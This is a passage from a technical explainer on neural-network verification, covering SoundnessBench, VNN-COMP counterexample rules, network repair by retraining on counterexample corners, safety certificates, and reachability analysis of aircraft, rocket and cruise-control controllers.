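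Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to close this gap. They trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples in total, so they know that "safe" is the wrong answer for those instances. The planted counterexamples had to be hard to find because most verifiers start with a gradient attack, and if it found one, the run would end before the proof procedure started.

For each planted counterexample, the researchers choose a random change to an ordinary input and a wrong class for the network to predict there. Training then has two aims. The network should make the wrong prediction at the planted point but resist attacks everywhere else nearby. These aims conflict, and two adjustments help:

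- The training stops rewarding the wrong prediction once its score leads by a small margin. With the usual loss function the lead keeps growing, which makes the point easier for an attack to find.
- Training against each newly found attack tended to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones. The researchers therefore keep a window of recent attacks and train against all of them.

The benchmark contains instances with planted counterexamples, keeping only those where a stronger attack, run afterwards, fails. It also contains instances without planted counterexamples, so that a developer can't assume that every answer is "unsafe". The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α-β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

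The 2026 competition included a version with 60 instances.

| Tool | Credited "safe" verdicts | Credited counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Some of the penalties may be for missing or invalid counterexamples, which the organisers also penalise, rather than for false "safe" verdicts. CORA found no counterexamples but received no penalties, so it left the other 46 instances undecided, which is correct for a verifier that can't decide. The α-β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped its tool find so many of the counterexamples.

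SAT ReLU, another benchmark with known answers, encodes 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic puzzles as networks. Its counterexamples are isolated points, so a solver cannot choose an interior point. Four tools solved all 100 instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool used as a baseline, received 14 penalties.

### How VNN-COMP judges counterexamples

In VNN-COMP, a tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for an incorrect one. It gets zero points for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". When tools return different verdicts, a tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, or its verdict counts as incorrect.

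The rules for a valid counterexample changed after a problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools twice that year, once with no tolerance and once accepting outputs that missed the unsafe set by up to one millionth. The table shows how many main-track results counted as incorrect.

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
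| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The more lenient rule produced 495 errors instead of 62 because it accepted more counterexamples, each of which could contradict other tools' "safe" verdicts. The drop in credited "safe" verdicts accounts for all the additional errors. The tools NNV and nnenum also swapped places in the ranking.

Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter procedure that the organisers adopted for 2026. They ignore any output values that a tool submits and use only the input. This input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. They then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. There are three possible results:

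- If the output satisfies the unsafe conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and it refutes any tool that answered "safe".
- If the output misses them by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool.
- If the output misses by more than that, the result is incorrect.

Under these rules, (0.75, 0.75) would refute a "safe" verdict for the small network, while (0.7499995, 0) would earn points without refuting one. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. A fixed program makes the decision repeatable, but it also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline point can still differ between implementations.

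The verifier Agate had a late bug in the step that writes out counterexamples, which made many of them invalid. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers where the best tools found 662 violations, Agate received 661 penalties and scored −97,530 points, although its search may well have found many of the violations. Engineers should therefore replay points from the delivered file, since the verifier's internal check would not reveal this kind of error.

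A good competition record doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. A guess gains points on average if it is right more than 93.75% of the time, and a wrong "safe" verdict is penalised only if another tool refutes it or the organisers know the answer. SobolBox only searches for the network's highest and lowest outputs, and answers "safe" if none of the values it finds is unsafe. It earned credit for 115 "safe" verdicts on ACAS Xu in 2026, although its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

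Vibecheck, which came second overall, has no penalties among its 3,108 solved instances in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The score is strong evidence that the program usually works, but it could still have errors that no competing tool exposed.

### When the verifier runs out of time

Timeouts are common on hard problems. In one set of tests described by Ladner and colleagues, α-β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 image-classifier instances within 1,000 seconds each. On the hardest of the six networks, it failed to settle 14% of instances. An instance that times out has not been shown to be safe, and any counterexample set from the interrupted run is incomplete.

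A set from an interrupted run can still be useful if the verifier records where it stopped. Suppose it splits the small network's square along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0, finishes the upper right half, and runs out of time. It has found the right-hand and top pieces of C, which cover 12.5% of the square, and the other half of the square is unexplored.

The pieces found so far form an inner approximation that covers 12.5% of the square. Adding the unexplored half gives an outer approximation that covers 62.5%. The true share, 14.06%, lies between the two. If the report left out the unexplored region, a reader might take the inner approximation for the complete set and miss the bottom tip.

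If a verifier that follows one piece at a time is interrupted, it can report the pieces it has completed, but one that works layer by layer may not have completed any. Either kind should save the input constraints of every unfinished piece so that someone can block those inputs or continue the analysis later.

### What to report with a counterexample set

The table lists what a recipient needs, using the small network as an example. If the exact question, the type of set or the network version is missing, nobody can judge what the set covers, so the recipient should reject it. Other gaps may be acceptable if the recipient can fill them with their own tests.

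| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed inputs and unsafe set, with strict or non-strict signs | −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1; unsafe if y ≥ 1.5 |
| Type of set: exact, inner, outer or probabilistic | exact; three polytopes that share only edges |
| Coverage, and how it was established | 100%, by exact analysis |
| Time limit and unexplored regions | one hour; no regions left |
| Arithmetic and tolerances | 64-bit; solver tolerance one millionth; no tolerance in replays |
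| Network version | file name and checksum; program and hardware used for replays |
| Units and input scaling | none; the network receives x1 and x2 directly |
| Verifier version and settings, and the meaning of its verdicts | version number and settings file; SAT means unsafe |
| An interior counter-input for each piece, with its output | (0.9, 0): 1.8; (0.75, 0.875): 1.625; (0.75, −0.875): 1.625 |
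| Replays inside the set | all corners of all three pieces; none safe |
| Search outside the set | 3,000 random inputs; none unsafe, so less than about 0.1% missed with 95% confidence |
| Independent proof that the remaining inputs are safe | certificate file and checker version, or "none" |

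## Using the set to repair networks and to find unsafe starting states

An engineer with a checked set of counterexample inputs can sometimes block those inputs. When that isn't possible, as with an aircraft that can't choose where an intruder comes from, the engineer has to change the network until the set is empty. The engineer can use the inputs in the set as training examples.

### Retraining on the corners of the set

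*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* builds a repair loop around the exact analysis. The engineer supplies the unsafe network, its training data, the safety properties and a limit on how much performance the network may lose. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the complete counter-input set of the current network for every property, as a list of polytopes.
2. If all the sets are empty and the performance is within the limit, stop and return the network.
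3. List the corners of every polytope, with the network's output at each.
4. Replace each unsafe output with the nearest safe one.
5. Add these corrected examples to the training data, retrain, and go back to step 1.

Step 4 is necessary because there is usually no safe network to supply the correct outputs. If Δy is the shortest step from an unsafe output y to a side of the unsafe set, the new target is y + (1 + α)Δy, where α is a small positive number that puts the target just past that side.

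The three pieces of the small network's set have six different corners. At (1, 1) and (1, −1) the output is 2, so Δy = −0.5, and with α = 0.01 the target is 1.495. At the other four corners the output is 1.5, so Δy is zero and the formula leaves the target at 1.5, which is still unsafe. Adding a fixed margin would avoid this.

Suppose the first round of retraining lowers both output weights from 1 to 0.8. The highest output is then 1.6, and the counter-inputs shrink from 14.06% to 3.2% of the square. If the second round lowers the weights to 0.74, the highest output is 1.48 and the set is empty. But the output at (0.5, 0) has dropped from 1 to 0.74, and the network may now miss its performance limit. The original training data counteract such losses, but the loop is not guaranteed to end.

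### Do the corners suffice?

The paper argues that the corners of the polytopes represent the whole set of counter-inputs. Its training problem adds the ordinary training error to the largest error over all counter-inputs, and the error at a counter-input grows with the distance from its output to the nearest safe output. The network is affine on each polytope, so every corner of the output piece comes from a corner of the input piece. The paper concludes that the largest distance occurs at a corner.

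This is true if the unsafe set has only one side, because the distance is then a linear expression. With several sides, the distance is the smallest of several linear expressions, which can peak in the middle of a piece. Suppose outputs from 0.9 to 1.1 were unsafe in the small network. In the right-hand triangle, the counter-inputs would fill the strip from x1 = 0.45 to x1 = 0.55. All four corners of the strip have an output of 0.9 or 1.1, so none of them needs correction. The worst output, 1.0, occurs halfway across the strip. The same happens in the top and bottom triangles, so retraining on the corners would not correct the network.

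The unsafe sets in the paper's aircraft experiments have four sides. Their corners can still be useful, because some may lie well inside the unsafe set.

Retraining also moves the boundaries between linear regions, so the new network may be safe at every old corner but unsafe somewhere between them. The corners are sensible training examples, but proving that the new network is safe requires recomputing the set.

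### Why an empty set is a proof

Step 1 starts over with the new weights in every round. By the extraction theorem, an empty set then proves that the network is safe, regardless of how the weights were produced.

Adversarial training also retrains a network on inputs that cause failures, but it finds them by searching. If the search finds fewer after retraining, the network may have improved, or the remaining failures may have become harder to find. Suppose retraining left the small network's output weights at 0.751. Its highest output would be 1.502, and counter-inputs would make up 0.067% of the square. A test with 1,000 random inputs would have a 51% chance of missing them all, but an exact analysis would still find them.

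The proof still depends on the program, and the possible flaw in its over-approximation filter could stop the loop too early.

### Repairing aircraft and rocket controllers

The paper tests the loop on the same two groups of networks as the over-approximation filter: the HorizontalCAS networks, which are related to ACAS Xu, and the rocket-landing controllers.

| | Collision avoidance | Rocket landing |
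|---|---|---|
| Size of each network | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | 9 inputs, 100 ReLUs |
| Unsafe networks | 11 of 45 | 3, each repaired five times |
| Successful repairs | 11 of 11 | 15 of 15 |
| Rounds | 2 to 14 | 2 to 6 |
| Time per repair | 8 seconds to 18 minutes | 5 to 44 minutes |
| Change in performance | −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points of accuracy | −16.5% to +8.8% of the average reward |

Nine of the 11 aircraft networks needed two or three rounds and less than a minute. Accuracy fell on one of them. The accuracy gains on the others may come from the extra training on the original data, since the paper doesn't compare the repaired networks with ones that had the same extra training without the corrected examples.

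Two of the three aircraft properties seem inconsistent with the paper's scoring rule. According to the paper, the system follows the advisory with the *highest* score, but all three properties forbid "clear of conflict" from having the *lowest*. That makes sense for the first property, where the intruder is far away. In the other two, the intruder is straight ahead and close, so "clear of conflict" should have the lowest score. Either the paper misstates the scoring or the properties, or the loop enforced the wrong requirement. The loop would succeed in both cases because it enforces a property as written.

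The rocket networks learned by trial and error from rewards, so there were no training examples to correct. Instead, the program starts a practice landing from each corner of the counter-input set and gives a penalty of −30 for every unsafe action. It mixes these landings with experience from the original training.

The rocket's two properties apply when it is leaning to one side and may still be turning that way. In that state, the network must not set both the main engine's angle and the side thrusters in the wrong direction. The network's last step passes its outputs through tanh, a curved function that normally rules out an exact analysis. But tanh never changes a number's sign, and the unsafe sets depend only on signs, so the program can analyse the network without the tanh step.

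The two properties cover neighbouring states that require opposite actions, and repairing a network to satisfy one sometimes made it violate the other. The loop detected these cases because it checks both properties in every round. No such cases occurred on the aircraft networks, where the properties cover regions that are far apart.

The paper calls the losses in performance trivial, but a 16.5% loss of reward is hard to dismiss. Some of the rocket's state variables, such as its speed, have no upper bound, so the researchers used the ranges that occurred in training. The proofs therefore don't cover a rocket outside those ranges.

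### Enumeration during the training of safety certificates

Computing the exact set in every round is impossible for many larger problems. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (October 2026) uses an approximate set to choose training examples and a separate verifier for the proof.

The network in this case is a certificate, not a controller. It assigns a number V to every state of a physical system, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot arm. The states with V ≤ 0 form the certified region. The certificate is valid if two conditions hold for every state in the region:

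- The state itself is safe.
- The next state of the system is also in the region.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in the region stays in it and stays safe for as long as it runs. The counterexample inputs are the states in the region that break either condition.

The previous method searched for violations with a gradient attack. When the attack found none, the method called a slow but complete verifier, which often found a violation the attack had missed, and training resumed. The new method finds boxes full of violations, much as RF-ProVe does, and draws its training examples from them. If it finds no violations for a set number of rounds, it calls the same complete verifier, which either proves the certificate valid or returns a new violation.

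The table gives averages over three runs. The certified share is the percentage of truly safe states that lie inside the certified region, estimated by simulation.

| Task | State variables | Certified share: attack | Certified share: boxes | Seconds: attack | Seconds: boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.94% | 97.39% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.26% | 94.59% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
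| RoboRacer | 4 | none | 61.62% | timeout | 1,729 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.94% | 45.02% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 49.02% | 69.87% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

The clearest gain is the much larger certified region on Robot Arm. The difference in time there is less certain because the attack's times have a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, which is only possible if one of the three runs took more than 19,000 seconds. The other two must have averaged about 2,000 seconds, not much longer than the new method took. On Cart Pole, the violations have curved boundaries that boxes fit poorly, and the certified region was no larger than before.

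Training with the boxes also worked better than training with random samples. On Robot Arm, it produced a valid certificate after 2,129 rounds on average, while training with uniformly drawn violations produced none within 5,000 rounds.

The researchers then used the RoboRacer certificate to supervise a model racing car. A backup controller took over whenever the planned steering would have taken the car out of the certified region. In five simulated runs, the ordinary controller crashed every time, the backup controller alone crashed four times, and the supervised car never crashed. These results are encouraging but don't prove that the car itself is safe, because the verifier checks a simplified model of how the car moves.

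### A bad action and a harmful trajectory

So far, a counter-input has been an input that produces a single forbidden output. But when a network controls a physical system, harm often comes several steps after the decision that caused it, so a certificate has to account for later steps. For such a network, the more useful set may be the starting states that eventually lead to harm.

Each of the two sets can contain points that the other lacks. Let the small network control a machine whose position is x1, and let x2 be a fixed setting. At every step, the machine moves from x1 to x1 + y/4, and it hits a wall if x1 reaches 1.5.

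From (0.7, 0), the first output is 1.4, which the old property allows because it is below the threshold of 1.5. The machine moves to 1.05, where the output is 2.1, and hits the wall at the second step, so the starting state was harmful. From (0.5, 1), the first output is 1.5, which the old property forbids, but after two steps the machine has only reached 1.34.

*BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* (Goyal, Bergman and Duggirala, 2023) defines a counterexample as a starting state from which the system can reach an unsafe state. The paper studies systems without a neural network, but the definition also works with one.

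### Exact sets of starting states

Star sets can trace harm back to the start exactly if the system is linear and moves in discrete steps, so that

next state = A·(state) + B·(action),

where A and B are fixed matrices. The verifier begins with a star set of starting states. After it has passed this set through the network, every piece describes both the state and the action with the same coefficients α. If the state is c + Vα and the action is d + Wα, the next state is

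(Ac + Bd) + (AV + BW)α.

This is another star set with the same predicate. The coefficients still identify the starting state, so the extraction theorem applies to any later step.

The state and the action must share their coefficients. Without this link, the verifier might combine the state (0, 0) with an output of 2, which the small network gives only on the right-hand edge of the square. Tran and colleagues point out that polytope methods lose the link, which makes their errors grow quickly.

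For the machine, the position in the top triangle after one step is

α1 + (α1 + α2)/4 = 1.25·α1 + 0.25·α2.

The verifier passes the new states through the network again. The top and bottom triangles each split in two, making six pieces. The starting states that lead to harm within two steps are the part of the right-hand triangle with x1 ≥ 2/3, the small triangle with corners (2/3, 2/3), (0.6, 1) and (1, 1), and that small triangle's mirror image at the bottom. Together they cover 17.2% of the square.

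How much of the square is harmful depends on the number of steps allowed. With one step, only the right-hand edge is harmful, and it has no area. With no limit, every starting state outside the left-hand quarter and its boundary eventually leads to the wall, so 75% of the square is harmful.

When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it ever reaches a given state. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a trivial system that takes the network's output as its next state. They build a ReLU network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. Whether the system ever reaches a certain state then depends on whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. An exact set of harmful starting states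 should therefore come with a limit on the number of steps.

Factors the controller can't control, such as wind, may also affect the system. Goyal and colleagues give each of these factors its own coefficients, so the star set grows at every step. These coefficients represent only values that can occur, unlike the extra coefficients of a relaxed ReLU, so a starting state that fails for some wind is a real counterexample.

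Goyal and colleagues also sort the trajectories by when they are unsafe. A trajectory may cross a limit once or repeatedly. They record the possible patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches at each step according to whether the state is unsafe. Merging equivalent parts removed up to 67% of the graph's nodes.

### Cruise control

Most physical systems are nonlinear. Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of speed. As with sigmoid and tanh, the verifier has to enclose the resulting curved sets in larger ones, and the error from each step carries over into the next. NNV can therefore only compute over-approximations for these systems.

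The cruise-control network that Tran and colleagues analysed in 2020 illustrates both cases. It has five layers of 20 neurons each and acts every tenth of a second. At the start, the car it controls is travelling at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, 59 to 62 metres behind another car, which then brakes hard. For the next five seconds, the gap in metres must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the controlled car's speed. The required gap is 52 to 52.7 metres at the start, so all the starting states satisfy the rule.

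The researchers divided the other car's starting speed into six ranges and analysed each of them.

| Starting speed of the car in front (m/s) | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28, 28–29, 29–30 | safe | unsafe |
| 24–25, 25–26, 26–27 | unsafe | unsafe |

With the linear model, each range took between 9 and 20 seconds. The nonlinear model took 278 to 372 seconds per range.

A range is "unsafe" here if at least one starting state in it breaks the distance rule, even if other states in the range obey it and the cars don't collide. The limit of 27 metres per second is therefore only as precise as the ranges. NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of unsafe starting states for the linear model, but the network splits the star sets at every step, so their number grows quickly over the 50 steps.

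The results in the table come from a faster method, which encloses all the star sets in a single box at each step. This method proves that the three safe ranges are safe, but the box doesn't show which starting state led to which later state. When the box overlaps the unsafe set, NNV runs its usual 1,000 random simulations to look for a concrete failure. The simulations found one for all nine unsafe results, so harmful starting states are probably not very rare in these ranges.

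The small friction term in the nonlinear model has a surprisingly large effect. At these speeds, friction changes a car's acceleration by less than 0.05 metres per second squared, which shifts its position by about half a metre in five seconds. It also slows both cars. Either the network reacts strongly to tiny changes, or the two analyses differ in some other way.

### Checking actions against a proven rule

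A verifier does not have to follow every trajectory if someone has already proved which actions are safe in each state. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start from such a proof in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The proof covers a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions for each state. A controller that starts in a suitable state and always follows the rule stays safe forever. The verifier then only has to show that the network never chooses a forbidden action in the states the proof covers.

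This doesn't contradict Schilling and Zimmermann's result, because people have to find an envelope and a proof for each kind of system. A forbidden action breaks the rule that the proof depends on, but it isn't necessarily harmful, because the controller might still recover.

Such rules are rarely linear. For example, a car closing on another at speed v and braking at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. Ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions, so in 2024 Teuber and colleagues introduced Mosaic, which extends these verifiers to polynomial conditions.

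Mosaic encloses each nonlinear condition between linear ones and passes the resulting linear problem to an ordinary verifier. The verifier returns every polytope of inputs on which the network is affine and may violate the property. For each polytope, Mosaic substitutes the network's affine formula into the original polynomial condition, and a solver checks whether any input actually violates it. This check is much smaller than the original problem because it involves only the network's inputs, not its hidden neurons.

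Suppose the small network's output were unsafe at 1.5 + x2²/2 or above. In the right-hand triangle, the exact condition is 2·x1 ≥ 1.5 + x2²/2. Since x2² is never negative, a linear enclosure could use 2·x1 ≥ 1.5 instead. This would wrongly flag (0.8, 0.7), where the output of 1.6 is below the real threshold of 1.745. The solver keeps the resulting polytope because it also contains real violations, such as (0.9, 0). The polytope and the polynomial condition together describe the counter-inputs exactly.

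Mosaic also avoids analysing the same inputs repeatedly. In the aircraft study, simply expanding the property into linear cases could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

That study examined networks for vertical collision avoidance in the case where the intruder flies level. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLUs. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. For "do not climb", the linear enclosure alone produced spurious counterexamples, so the proof needed the solver. The other six networks were unsafe.

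| Previous advisory | Time to the first counterexample | Total time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | 2 minutes | 5.5 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | 5 minutes | 5.2 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | 58 minutes | 4.1 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | 22 minutes | 4.9 hours | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | 83 minutes | 3.7 hours | 5,259 |
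| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | 32 minutes | 4.5 hours | 7,846 |

In one of the examples that Teuber and colleagues followed forward in time, an aircraft was climbing on the system's advice when the network's output changed to an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Six seconds later, the aircraft nearly collided with the intruder.

The two safe verdicts cover only intruders in level flight and leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, even a partial search found counterexamples for both networks.
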